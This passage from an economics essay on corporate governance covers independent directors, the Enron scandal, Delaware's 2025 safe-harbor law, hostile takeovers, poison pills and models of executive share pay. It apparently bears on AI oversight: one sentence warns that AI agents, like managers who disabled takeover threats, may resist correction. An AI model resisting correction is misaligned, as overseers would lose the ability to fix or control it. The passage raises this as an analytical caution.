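Jensen's figures are less convincing as evidence about companies in general. He made the same calculation for 432 companies, and on his preferred measure the average company gained about $1.1 billion and the median $200 million. He argued that good supervision would have prevented most of the very large losses, and that the sample left out companies that had failed. But Honda, which he praised as one of the world's best car makers, is among the 35 worst performers, with a loss of $3.4 billion. Ford and Chrysler are also in that group. Some of GM's loss must therefore reflect a bad decade for car makers' shares rather than anything its board did.

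Jensen also acknowledged exceptions. General Electric cut its workforce by 104,000 during the 1980s without a crisis to force it, although he credited the chief executive, Jack Welch, rather than the board. General Dynamics adjusted quickly to shrinking demand for weapons after it appointed a new head in 1991 and tied bonuses to the share price. General Mills also changed direction without outside pressure, but took more than ten years to do it.

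### Did independent directors do better?

Because boards were passive, reformers tried to fill them with people who did not depend on the chief executive. In 1950 about half of a typical large company's directors were its own managers, and many of the others were its bankers or lawyers. Gordon estimates that independent directors held about 20 percent of board seats that year and 75 percent by 2005. The 1950 figure is rough because nobody separated independent outside directors from affiliated ones before 1970, but he thinks it is more likely to understate the change than exaggerate it.

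The definition of an outside director also became stricter. In 1962 the New York Stock Exchange counted anyone who was not a manager as an outside director. After corporate failures and bribery scandals in the 1970s, reformers began to ask for directors with no other business ties to the company. Delaware courts became more willing to defer to a board when independent directors had made the decision, including in takeover fights.

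Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black reviewed the research in 1999 and reported that most studies found little relation between independent directors and company performance, while several recent ones found that companies with more independent directors did worse. They then ran a large study of their own over a longer period and also found that greater board independence did not improve performance.

Economists have tried looking at particular tasks instead:

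| Task | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Selling the company | Buyers paid 62 percent above the market price where most directors were independent, and 41 percent elsewhere |
| Buying other companies | Shareholders lost almost nothing on average where most directors were independent, and 1.9 percent elsewhere; a study of banks found the opposite pattern |
| Setting executive pay | Little sign that independent directors did better than managers |
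| Preventing accounting fraud | Companies with more independent boards were less likely to have committed it |

The best-supported finding is that boards were less independent at companies that had probably falsified their accounts than at similar companies that had not. Several teams found this, using evidence such as SEC action to identify the first group. The difference may exist partly because honest managers are more willing to accept independent directors.

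The same difficulty affects the studies of performance. A company in trouble may appoint independent directors to reassure its investors, which would make independence look harmful. Companies may also choose whatever board suits them, as Demsetz and Lehn argued about ownership. A valuable effect could also be too small to detect. In Gordon's example, a quarter of companies each gain one cent in value per dollar. That comes to $30 billion in a $12 trillion stock market, but ordinary statistical methods might well miss it.

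Gordon thinks researchers have been wrong to look for the benefits of independent directors by comparing companies. More reliable accounts at one company also help investors judge its rivals, so independent directors may benefit the whole economy without making their own companies perform better than others. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for anyone who favours independent boards, because comparing companies could never refute it.

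In *Powerful Independent Directors*, Fogel, Ma and Morck (2021) measured how well connected each director was to other directors, then examined how share prices moved when a director died suddenly. Companies do not choose when such deaths happen, so a fall in the share price cannot have caused the director's departure. A company's value fell significantly when a well-connected independent director died, but not when other independent directors did. Investors apparently thought that many independent directors made no difference. They may have valued the well-connected ones for being better able to stand up to a chief executive, although these directors may also have brought useful contacts.

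### How often did poor results cost chief executives their jobs?

A board's most drastic power is to dismiss the chief executive. Michael Weisbach found that the chance of a chief executive leaving rose from 3 percent to 6 percent after two years of very poor returns to shareholders. Jerold Warner, Ross Watts and Karen Wruck found that the chance was 8.3 percent at the best-performing tenth of companies and 13.9 percent at the worst-performing tenth. Jensen, who reports both studies, considered this response to poor performance too small and too late.

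Boards shouldn't dismiss every chief executive whose company's share price falls, since the cause may be a recession or a change in the price of oil. A weak link between results and dismissals therefore doesn't by itself prove bad supervision. But these companies are among the worst performers, and it would be odd if so few of their chief executives were to blame.

Independent directors were slightly more willing to act. In Weisbach's sample from 1974 to 1983, chief executives at the worst-performing tenth of companies were about 5 percent more likely to leave if independent directors held over 60 percent of the seats than if they held under 40 percent. The difference disappeared in the following decade. Gordon attributes this to takeovers, which had put so much pressure on every company that the make-up of the board no longer mattered.

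Those numbers come from a period when boards were far less independent than they are now. Ma and Shleifer cite chief executives' shorter tenures as a sign that supervision has since become stronger. But chief executives can leave early for other reasons, and we can't tell from shorter tenures whether boards or shareholders were responsible for any stronger supervision.

### How Enron's board approved a conflict of interest

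Enron, an energy trading company, had the kind of board that reformers recommended. Nearly all its directors came from outside the company, and the chairman of its audit committee, which oversees the accounts, was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. In 1999 Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run private partnerships that would do business with Enron, so he would be bargaining against his own employer. Enron's code of conduct forbade this without special permission, which the board gave him twice that year.

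The directors required Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer to approve each deal, and board committees to review the deals once a year. This arrangement formally matched what Fama and Jensen prescribed, because Fastow proposed the deals and other people ratified and monitored them. But the two officers were Fastow's colleagues, and the directors relied on Enron's managers to tell them what the partnerships were doing.

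After the scheme collapsed, William Powers joined Enron's board to lead a committee of inquiry for the company. It reported in 2002 that the controls had been inadequate, that directors had not examined the deals closely enough and that managers had kept important facts from them. Fastow had made at least $30 million, and the partnerships had also helped Enron overstate its profits by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. Enron's shares fell from about $90 in August 2000 to less than a dollar by the time it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, which cost shareholders tens of billions of dollars. Self-dealing can cost far more than the insider takes, because he may have to falsify the accounts or neglect the business to get the money.

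The law punished people at Enron after investors had lost their money. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to six years in prison. Investors' lawyers recovered about $7.2 billion, nearly all from banks that had worked with Enron. The outside directors paid $13 million of their own money, which is unusual because insurers normally cover such payments.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Listed companies must now have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, which hires the auditor. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, as Arthur Andersen had done on a large scale at Enron. The New York Stock Exchange also began requiring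 most of its listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards.

Enron already had an audit committee of outsiders. Some of its members were not independent by a strict standard, since one received consulting fees from Enron and others worked for institutions that had accepted donations from the company or its chairman. The ban on such ties might have helped a little. The rules on certification and auditors address the problem more directly, because they put the people who produce the information at risk instead of relying on directors to notice that something is missing.

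The studies of accounting fraud suggest that boards like Enron's prevent some of it. One failure cannot show how often they do, since successes rarely make the news.

### Delaware relaxes its rules on self-dealing

Delaware has recently given directors more of the responsibility for policing conflicts of interest, mainly those of controlling shareholders, who can be as tempted as managers to profit at other shareholders' expense. Someone who owns 60 percent of a company and overcharges it by $10 million for an asset loses $6 million on her shares but still comes out $4 million ahead.

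Delaware's courts had become stricter about such deals. In a case involving Match Group, an online dating company, they applied the entire-fairness test more widely, and companies complained that they no longer knew how to get a deal safely approved, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026). To avoid the test, a controlling shareholder needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Some companies left Delaware or threatened to, which lawyers nicknamed "DExit".

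In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which created "safe harbors" for conflicted deals. If a deal meets the conditions, the law protects directors, officers and controlling shareholders from damages and from court orders to undo it. Either of the two approvals is now enough, unless the controlling shareholder is buying out everybody else to take the company private. Fox Rothschild's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* explains that the law also replaced the courts' open-ended inquiry into who controls a company with a fixed test based on votes and the right to appoint directors.

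Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the law. He claimed that Clearway had paid too much when it bought an asset from its controlling shareholder for $117 million, a purchase that a committee of disinterested directors had approved. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, he argued that the law was unconstitutional because it took away part of the court's power to do justice between the parties and because it wiped out claims that shareholders already had. The new rules also apply to past deals, unless a case had begun by February 17, 2025.

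On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both objections. It decided that the legislature was entitled to pass the law, but not whether Clearway paid a fair price or whether the new rules protect investors well. Most commentary on the ruling comes from law firms that advise companies and their directors. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) calls the new protections "common-sense", while opponents had attacked the bill as contrary to Delaware law.

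It is too early to know whether self-dealing will increase. A vote of the other shareholders would make an overpriced deal harder to pass, but a controlling shareholder can often choose a committee's approval instead. She usually has enough votes to decide who sits on the board, and the committee's members may want to keep their seats. Senate Bill 21 also limits shareholders' right to inspect a company's books and records, one of the ways they find out about a bad deal before they sue. In the earlier calculation, this limit lowers *q*, the chance of getting caught, and a safe harbour can reduce the penalty *P* to zero.

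## Did hostile takeovers discipline managers?

Fama and Jensen saw a takeover as the last resort against managers whose board had failed to supervise them. In a hostile takeover, a bidder offers to buy shares directly from the shareholders despite the directors' objections. In his 1965 article *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, the law professor Henry Manne explained how such bids could discipline managers. Until then, people had worried about mergers mainly as a threat to competition, a view that Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* calls simplistic.

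### Buying the votes

Poor management reduces a company's profits and therefore its share price. Suppose a company has 10 million shares, which sell for $70 under the present managers and would be worth $100 under better ones. A bidder offers $80 a share and buys 51 percent of the company for $408 million. She elects new directors, who replace the managers. Once the business improves, her shares are worth $510 million, so she has made $102 million before expenses.

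Economists use the term "market for corporate control" for buying enough voting shares to replace a company's management. Proxy contests are rare because a small shareholder who starts one gets almost none of the benefit, whereas a bidder who buys half the company gets half of it. The bidder also doesn't have to persuade anyone that the managers are bad, because she can pay shareholders for their shares. Her profit grows with the gap between the current share price and what the shares would be worth under better managers, so the worst managers should be the most likely to face a bid. Managers who know this have a reason to keep the share price up even if nobody ever bids.

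All this assumes that a low share price usually means poor management. It may instead reflect bad luck, or investors underrating research that will take ten years to pay off. A bidder who mistakes bad luck for bad management loses her own money, so she has good reason to look carefully. But if investors undervalue long-term projects, she could profit from removing managers who were right to pursue them. Jensen's *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers* cites an SEC study of 324 companies that found no sign of this. Companies that spent heavily on research were no more vulnerable to takeover, and share prices rose when companies announced increases in research spending.

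### Why small shareholders might refuse

*Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) identified a flaw in Manne's argument. Suppose a shareholder with 100 shares receives the $80 offer, which is binding only if the bidder gets a majority. She owns too few shares to affect the result. If the bid succeeds without her, each share she kept will be worth $100. If it fails, she still has her shares whether or not she accepted. She therefore does at least as well by refusing, and so does every other small shareholder. They all hold out for $100, the bid fails, and the shares stay at $70.

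A bidder who offers $100 makes nothing on the shares she buys and still has to pay her lawyers and bankers. So a company with thousands of small shareholders, the kind that most needs Manne's mechanism, may be safe from takeover no matter how badly its managers run it.

Grossman and Hart considered company charters that would make holding out less attractive. A charter might let a successful bidder take some value from the remaining shareholders, for example by selling company assets cheaply to another of her businesses. If shareholders expected this to leave their shares worth only $78, they would accept a bid of $80. They would be permitting limited self-dealing to reduce waste.

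American bidders also had a milder method, in which those who won a majority could often force through a merger that bought out the remaining shareholders at the offer price. A shareholder who expects $80 either way gains nothing by refusing the offer. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan propose a solution to the free-rider problem and consider their solution closely related to American takeover law.

Shleifer and Vishny (1986), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, offered a partial solution that needs no special rules. Suppose the bidder already owns 10 percent of the company, or 1 million shares, which she bought at $70. She offers everyone else $100. She breaks even on the shares she buys, but makes $30 on each share she already had, or $30 million altogether. If *s* is the fraction she already owns, *V*₀ the company's value under the old managers, *V*₁ its value under the new ones and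 *C* the cost of the bid, she gains only if

*s* × (*V*₁ − *V*₀) > *C*.

With 1 percent of the shares she would make just $3 million, which might not cover her expenses. Building a larger stake quietly was difficult because federal law in the 1980s required anyone who passed 5 percent to disclose it within ten days. Zeckhauser and Pound found that other shareholders gained when someone accumulated a large new stake, and that they gained most when investors thought the buyer wanted control.

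### Too much cash

Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers were especially likely to waste money at companies that had more cash than good uses for it. He called this excess free cash flow and defined it as the cash left after a company has funded every project whose future profits, discounted at the rate investors could earn elsewhere, are worth more than the project costs.

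Suppose a company generates $100 million in cash a year, and investors can earn 10 percent elsewhere. The company has only $40 million of projects that would earn at least that much, so its free cash flow is $60 million. If the managers put the $60 million into projects that earn 5 percent, they add $3 million a year to profits indefinitely. Investors who require 10 percent value that at $30 million, so half of the $60 million is lost. But the managers get the usual rewards of empire building, and they have new jobs to offer their subordinates. By spending the company's own cash, they also avoid asking investors for more, which would give investors a chance to examine their plans.

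Managers could promise to pay the cash out as dividends, but they can cut dividends later, so Jensen proposed debt instead. If the company borrows $600 million at 10 percent and uses it to buy back shares, shareholders get $600 million immediately and the managers have to pay $60 million of interest every year, which uses up the free cash flow. If they don't pay, the lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court. Debt is a form of bonding, in Jensen and Meckling's terms. It is also risky, since a company with no spare cash may not survive a bad year. Jensen thought it much less useful for fast-growing companies, which have to ask investors for money regularly anyway.

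A leveraged buyout takes this remedy furthest. A small group of investors buys the whole company, mainly with borrowed money that the company must repay. Jensen reported that debts of ten times the owners' investment were not uncommon, and that top managers frequently received 15 to 20 percent of the shares. These managers bear far more of the cost of waste than managers at a typical large company. The investors own most of the remaining shares and control the board, so a buyout largely reverses the separation of ownership and control.

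Jensen admitted in 1986 that no one could judge buyouts properly until they had survived another recession. Very few had gone bankrupt by then. A recession came in 1990, and the economists Bengt Holmström and Steven Kaplan later reported that roughly a third of the buyouts completed after 1985 had defaulted. Investors had evidently borrowed too much in the later deals, though a company can default and still be better run than before.

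Jensen drew much of his evidence from the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which brought oil companies huge amounts of cash. Consumption then fell, and the industry needed to shrink. The ten largest companies, which had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984, kept drilling even though, by the estimates Jensen cites, each dollar spent on finding oil produced at most 90 cents of value and sometimes less than 60. They also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil acquired a retailer and Exxon a maker of office equipment. Investors seem to have noticed that exploration was wasteful, because oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more of it, whereas the shares of other industrial companies tended to rise when they announced more investment.

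Takeovers forced the oil companies to cut back. According to Jensen, shareholders gained a total of more than $17 billion when Chevron bought Gulf, Texaco bought Getty and Du Pont bought Conoco. Phillips and Unocal stayed independent, but under the threat of takeover they borrowed heavily, bought back shares, sold assets and cut their spending. Arco did much the same voluntarily. Shareholders in these three companies gained between 20 and 35 percent, or $6.6 billion in total. Phillips and Unocal are good evidence that a takeover threat can change what managers do even if they keep their jobs.

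### The takeovers of the 1980s

Ma and Shleifer report that 143 companies, or 28 percent of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies, lost their independence during the 1980s. Very large companies had previously been too expensive for most bidders. Junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower has a poor credit rating, let a small bidder borrow against the assets of a much larger target.

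Not all these takeovers were hostile. *Characteristics of Targets of Hostile and Friendly Takeovers* follows 454 companies that were in the Fortune 500 in 1980. From 1981 to 1985, other buyers or the companies' own managers bought 82 of them, and 40 of those deals began with a hostile bid. In the whole economy, only 40 of about 3,300 deals in 1986 were hostile tender offers, made directly to shareholders against the managers' wishes. Jensen argues that this figure is misleading because managers agreed to many other deals only to avoid a hostile one.

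A target's resistance usually failed once a serious contest began. *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s* (Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) examines all 62 hostile contests from 1984 to 1986 priced at $50 million or more. Only 12 of the targets stayed independent.

Jensen estimates that mergers and acquisitions of all kinds earned selling shareholders $346 billion between 1977 and 1986, in 1986 dollars. Hostile bidders had historically paid more than 30 percent above the market price on average, and by the mid-1980s they were paying about 50 percent above it. The bidders' own shareholders gained only about 4 percent in hostile takeovers and nothing in ordinary mergers. Grossman and Hart's argument predicts such a lopsided split, because in their account small shareholders hold out for nearly all the gain, but competition between bidders would also push up the price.

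Whether bidders targeted the worst managers is less clear. Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found in 1989 that boards tended to dismiss chief executives whose companies did worse than others in the same industry, while hostile bidders tended to target companies in industries that were doing badly as a whole. Takeovers may therefore have dealt with failures that boards overlooked. For example, the directors of an oil company that wasted money on drilling could reassure themselves that its competitors wasted at least as much.

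Many hostile bidders made their money by breaking up conglomerates, which are companies with businesses in unrelated industries. Bhide (1988) found that hostile takeovers had only two significant consequences, which were to reverse earlier diversification into unrelated businesses and to move some businesses into private ownership. His analysis suggested that both were good for the economy. But managers had often assembled the conglomerates in the 1960s by buying other companies, so hostile takeovers partly corrected mistakes that managers had made through earlier acquisitions. Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *Takeovers in the '60s and the '80s*, also stress the role of antitrust policy. In the 1960s regulators readily stopped companies from buying competitors, which encouraged companies to expand into other industries. The rules became much looser in the 1980s.

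### Where did the gains come from?

A higher share price shows that shareholders have become richer, but the company may be no better run. *The Merger Boom* (Browne and Rosengren, 1987) summarises an October 1987 conference at which economists disagreed about whether takeovers made companies more efficient. Those who studied share prices thought takeovers did. Those who studied company accounts found that most acquisitions did not raise profits, and suspected that overconfident buyers had paid too much. Jensen replied that if overpayment explained the sellers' gains, the buyers' shareholders would have systematically lost money, and they did not.

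Researchers still disagree. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen with helping to make the governance of American companies more efficient. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* reviews the research on mergers and concludes that the market for corporate control "produces no meaningful benefits at all". But most mergers are friendly, and some are the empire building that hostile bids were supposed to stop, so research on all mergers may not show the benefits of the hostile ones.

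Shleifer and Summers (1988) raised a different objection in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, arguing that most of shareholders' gain probably came at the expense of employees, suppliers and others who dealt with the company. Suppose $200 million of the $300 million increase in the example comes from cutting pay that the old managers had informally promised to long-serving workers. Shareholders are still $300 million better off, but only $100 million of that is new wealth.

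Companies depend on many promises that no court would enforce. A young engineer may spend years learning skills useful to only one employer because she expects a secure job later. She will do so only if she trusts the managers to keep their word, so shareholders benefit from hiring trustworthy managers and making them hard to remove. Once she has the skills, though, shareholders can profit from breaking the promise, and a hostile takeover lets them do so. Other workers may then refuse to rely on such promises, which would make future shareholders poorer.

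Shleifer and Summers pointed to airlines, where takeovers had led to wage cuts. Jensen replied that the cuts were inevitable after deregulation had let in cheaper competitors. He also cited a study of acquisitions in Michigan by James Medoff and Charles Brown, which found that wages and employment were higher afterwards than would have been expected without them. Most of the companies in that study were small, so it is weak evidence about hostile bids for very large ones. Shleifer and Summers's objection matters even if they overestimated how much workers lost, because it means that shareholders can sometimes be better off with managers they cannot easily remove.

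### How managers fought back

By the mid-1980s, managers had a powerful new defence in the poison pill, which the lawyer Martin Lipton had devised in 1982. It gives every shareholder except a hostile bidder the right to buy new shares at a discount if the bidder's stake passes a limit, such as 20 percent.

Suppose a bidder buys 2 million of the 10 million shares at $70, for $140 million. The pill then lets the other shareholders buy one new share at $35 for each share they own, and they buy 8 million. The bidder's stake falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. The company is now worth $980 million, including the $280 million it has just received, and each of its 18 million shares is worth about $54. The bidder has lost $31 million to the other shareholders. Few bidders have ever been willing to trigger a pill.

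Directors can adopt a poison pill without asking shareholders, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the pill in 1985. Directors can also cancel it, so a bidder must either persuade them to cancel it or replace them. Replacing them is slow when the board is staggered, because shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year and a bidder must win two annual elections to gain a majority. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids from 1996 to 2000 and found that no bidder had won control through elections against an effective staggered board. Targets with such a board stayed independent 61 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for other targets.

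Managers also sought protection from state legislatures. Jensen listed 12 states that had passed antitakeover laws by 1987, including New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio. Under Indiana's law, a bidder whose stake passed 20 percent could vote the new shares only if the other shareholders agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in April 1987, and *Are Hostile Takeovers Different?* describes it as the model for many later proposals. "Business combination" laws in other states stopped a bidder from merging with the target for several years unless the target's board had approved beforehand. That made it harder to use the target's assets to repay the money borrowed for the bid.

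The Business Roundtable, which represented the chief executives of the 200 largest companies, lobbied hard for restrictions on takeovers. Employees and suppliers who feared a takeover had their own reasons to support the managers, as Browne and Rosengren point out, and state politicians did not want to lose a local employer. The managers had less success in Washington, where Congress had considered dozens of bills by August 1987 without passing any.

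These defences can help shareholders. A pill gives directors time to find a higher bidder, and it can protect shareholders from feeling forced to accept a poor offer because they fear that others will. In 2010 Air Products bid for Airgas, eventually offering $70 a share. Airgas shareholders elected three of the bidder's nominees to the board, but the board was staggered, and Air Products gave up in 2011 after a Delaware judge let the board keep its pill. In 2015 Airgas agreed to a sale to another company for $143 a share. A rising stock market explains part of the difference, but the directors seem to have been right to refuse.

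That outcome is not typical. Gregg Jarrell, a former chief economist of the SEC, told the 1987 conference that when a defence stops a takeover altogether, the target's share price typically falls back to where it began.

### What managers did with their protection

The state laws let economists see how managers behave when a hostile bid becomes harder. These laws apply to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories are, so two neighbouring factories in Ohio could belong to companies under different takeover laws. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared how such factories changed after one company's state passed a business combination law and the other's did not. A recession in Ohio would affect both factories, so it could not easily explain a difference between them.

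"Enjoying the Quiet Life?" found that companies protected from takeovers paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. These companies closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. Their managers seemed to prefer a quiet life to expanding their companies. This fits Adam Smith's complaint about negligence better than Jensen's about reckless growth, although it doesn't explain what the oil companies did.

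The rise in wages partly supports Shleifer and Summers, because it suggests that the threat of takeover had been holding wages down. But managers could have kept their promises to workers without productivity falling. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found in 2010 that performance fell after these laws only in industries with little competition. In other industries, competition may have been enough to discipline managers without the threat of takeover.

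Later researchers have questioned whether studies of the laws support these conclusions. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in 2016 that the laws made almost no difference to bidders, because any board could already stop them with a poison pill. If so, something else must have caused the changes in wages and productivity. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry added in 2018 that a law's effect depended on court decisions and on the defences a company already had, and that some companies had lobbied for the laws themselves. Those companies may have expected trouble, in which case their later results would have been poor anyway. Accounting for these facts changed several of the earlier studies' results.

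In a 2017 paper, Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied hostile bids and 17 kinds of takeover law from 1965 to 2014. They found that business combination laws had no noticeable effect on the number of hostile bids, but "fair price" laws, which stop a bidder from paying the last shareholders less than the first, reduced it. Companies with more legal protection overall were worth less, but received higher premiums when somebody bid for them.

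So economists know less than they once thought about how managers behave when they are safe from takeover. There is much better evidence that takeovers and serious takeover threats changed particular companies than that the general threat of takeover disciplined managers at other companies.

### After the hostile bid

Hostile takeovers became far less common after 1989. Managers' defences against takeovers contributed, though nobody can say exactly how much of the decline they caused. Financing also became scarce. Drexel Burnham Lambert, the bank that dominated the junk bond market, went bankrupt in February 1990, and a recession made lenders cautious.

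Managers clearly did weaken hostile takeovers as a corrective, using powers that dispersed shareholders had left them. They influenced who sat on the board and could spend the company's money on lawyers and lobbyists. The better a corrective works at replacing bad managers, the more reason managers have to disable it, and shareholders pay for both sides of the fight. Anyone who cites the company as a reassuring precedent for AI has to allow for agents who resist correction in this way.

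But managers could not block takeovers on their own. They needed judges to uphold the poison pill and legislators to pass antitakeover laws, and neither worked for them. Lawmakers could refuse, as Congress did. Managers succeeded in the states partly because many voters also disliked takeovers, perhaps for good reason if Shleifer and Summers were right that shareholders gained partly at the expense of employees.

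Other methods now do much of what hostile bids once did. Leveraged buyouts grew into the private equity industry, which completed $350 billion of deals in 2019, according to Ma and Shleifer. It has not replaced listed companies, though Jensen predicted in 1989 that it would. Private equity firms usually negotiate with the board instead of fighting it. Boards also began to pay managers largely in shares and options, which made a high takeover price attractive to managers. Activist hedge funds buy small stakes and press for changes, sometimes including a sale of the company. *Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids* (Burkart and Lee, 2015) argues that these funds can broker takeovers that a bidder would not have attempted alone.

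## Did paying managers in shares align them with shareholders?

Managers fought hostile bids, but they had little reason to oppose share pay. In Jensen and Meckling's model, a manager wastes less when he owns more of the company, and paying him partly in shares increases his stake. But a manager with most of his wealth in one company also bears risks he cannot control, and he will want extra pay for bearing them.

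### How large should the manager's share be?

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use what has become the standard model of this trade-off. In its simplest form, a manager's effort adds *e* dollars to the company's results, and luck adds or subtracts a random amount with variance σ². He receives a salary plus a fraction *b* of the results. (Here *b* is his share of the results, not his private gain from waste, as it was earlier.)

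Effort costs him *ce*²/2, so each extra dollar of results is harder to produce than the last. He works until the next dollar costs him as much as it pays him, which happens when *ce* = *b*. He also dislikes risk, and would give up *rb*²σ²/2 of his pay to be rid of the luck in it, where *r* measures how strongly he dislikes it. The company has to make that up in salary. The best *b* therefore maximises the value of his effort, minus what the effort and the risk cost him:

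*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²σ²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives

*b* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

If luck didn't affect results, or the manager didn't mind risk, *b* would be 1 and he would bear every gain and loss, like a sole owner. His share is smaller when luck affects results more or he dislikes risk more.

Suppose that *r* and *c* are both 0.1, with money measured in millions of dollars, and that luck has a standard deviation of $20 million, so σ² is 400. Then *rc*σ² is 4, and the manager should get 20 percent of the results. With that share, he adds $2 million at a personal cost of $200,000, and the risk costs him $800,000, which leaves a net gain of $1 million. If he received all the results, he would add $10 million at a personal cost of $5 million, but the risk would cost him $20 million.

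Suppose the same manager runs a company worth $1 billion, whose value might easily move by $200 million in a year. If his effort adds no more than before, his best share falls to 0.25 percent. If the same effort adds ten times as much, *c* falls to a hundredth of its old value and his best share is 20 percent again. His best share therefore depends on what kind of work he does. A good strategy is worth far more in a large company than in a small one, while cancelling an office refit saves the same amount in both.

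The formula also assumes an agent who wants money, which may not describe an AI system.

### Work that nobody can measure

Most jobs include some tasks that an employer can measure and some that she can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that tying pay strongly to the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose a builder is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee, and will divide his time between speed and careful workmanship as the homeowner asks. The homeowner offers a bonus for finishing early. Every hour he spends on workmanship now costs him part of the bonus, so in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model he spends none. If careless work would make the job worthless, the best bonus is zero, even if she can measure speed and the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward punctuality, while commercial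 construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

They make the same argument about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers might neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. They might also cheat to raise the scores, as a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

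A chief executive's performance is measured by this year's profit. Research, safety and employees' trust matter too, but they show up in profits late or not at all. This is a good argument for paying chief executives in shares instead of profit bonuses, because investors try to value future profits as well as present ones. But a share price reflects only what investors know or can guess, and a chief executive has a lot of influence over that.

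### How much did chief executives have at stake?

A manager's pay-performance sensitivity is the change in his wealth for each dollar of change in shareholders' wealth. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, Jensen and Murphy (1990) estimated that American chief executives gained or lost $3.25 for every $1,000 shareholders gained or lost. The figure includes pay, options, shares they already owned and the risk of dismissal. A chief executive who wasted $100 million of shareholders' wealth would therefore lose about $325,000.

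Shareholdings provided most of even this small incentive, yet most chief executives owned only a trivial fraction of their company. Jensen and Murphy suspected that political hostility to high pay, both inside and outside companies, kept boards from offering stronger rewards. In *CEO Incentives* (1990), an article for managers, they added that chief executives' pay varied no more than ordinary employees' pay. They thought how companies paid their chief executives mattered more than how much.

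Whether $3.25 per $1,000, or 0.325 percent, is too little depends on how the value of a manager's effort changes with company size. It is slightly more than the best share in the example where effort adds no more in a large company, but far below the 20 percent that would be best if the value of effort grew with the company.

Ma and Shleifer offer a different reply. A chief executive might hold all his wealth in a 5 percent stake, worth $50 million, in a $1 billion company. If he spends $100 million of the company's money on a project that returns nothing, he loses $5 million, or 10 percent of his wealth. They find it implausible that he would value the prestige of a bigger company that much. American data on managers' wealth are scarce, but Ma and Shleifer cite a study of Swedish companies in which the average chief executive had 45 percent of his wealth in his own company's shares.

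The reply holds for a manager who owns 5 percent of the company, but at Jensen and Murphy's sensitivity the project needs to bring him only $325,000 worth of prestige or extra pay to make up for his loss. Losing that much would hurt if it were a tenth of his wealth, but he may expect to earn it back by running a larger company.

### The shift to options and shares

An option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, usually the current market price. Suppose a chief executive receives options on 100,000 shares at $50. If the price rises to $70, he gains $2 million. If it falls to $30, shareholders lose $20 a share but he loses only the chance of a gain, so options encourage risk-taking more than shares do.

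Options can also reward mediocre results. If the company pays no dividends and its share price grows by 5 percent a year, the price rises from $50 to about $81 after ten years, and the manager makes $3.1 million. Shareholders who could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere would have turned the same $50 into about $130.

In 1993 Congress tried to restrain executive pay by limiting how much of it listed companies could deduct from their taxable profits. They could deduct no more than $1 million a year for each of their top five executives, unless the pay depended on performance. Options granted at the market price counted as performance pay, but salaries did not. At the 35 percent tax rate then in force, paying someone $5 million in salary could cost a company $1.4 million more in tax than paying $1 million in salary and $4 million in options. Some companies whose executives earned less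 than $1 million raised their salaries to the limit.

The rule probably encouraged companies to grant options, but option grants had already grown during the 1980s. Accounting standards also encouraged them. Until the mid-2000s, companies did not have to count ordinary options as an expense, so directors could treat them as nearly free. Congress abolished the exception for performance pay in 2017.

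Pay did become much more sensitive to results after 1980, mainly because of options, as Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman reported in 1998. Ma and Shleifer reproduce figures for about a hundred large companies, where shares and options grew from none of top managers' pay in the early twentieth century to most of it in the twenty-first. Jensen and Murphy had wanted shares and options to replace existing salaries, but companies often added them on top.

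It is harder to tell whether companies did better as a result. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found in 1988 that large American companies were generally worth more, relative to their assets, when managers owned more of the shares. At very high levels of ownership, where nobody could challenge the managers, value seemed to fall. But this may be partly because managers hold on to shares in companies they expect to do well.

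*Performance for pay?*, by contrast, found that companies in the top tenth for chief executives' pay, after allowing for industry and size, did about 9 percent worse than expected over the next three years. The shortfall was greater where incentive pay was higher. This does not prove that the pay caused the shortfall, because boards may have been most generous after a run of good luck that was about to end.

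### Backdated options and managed earnings

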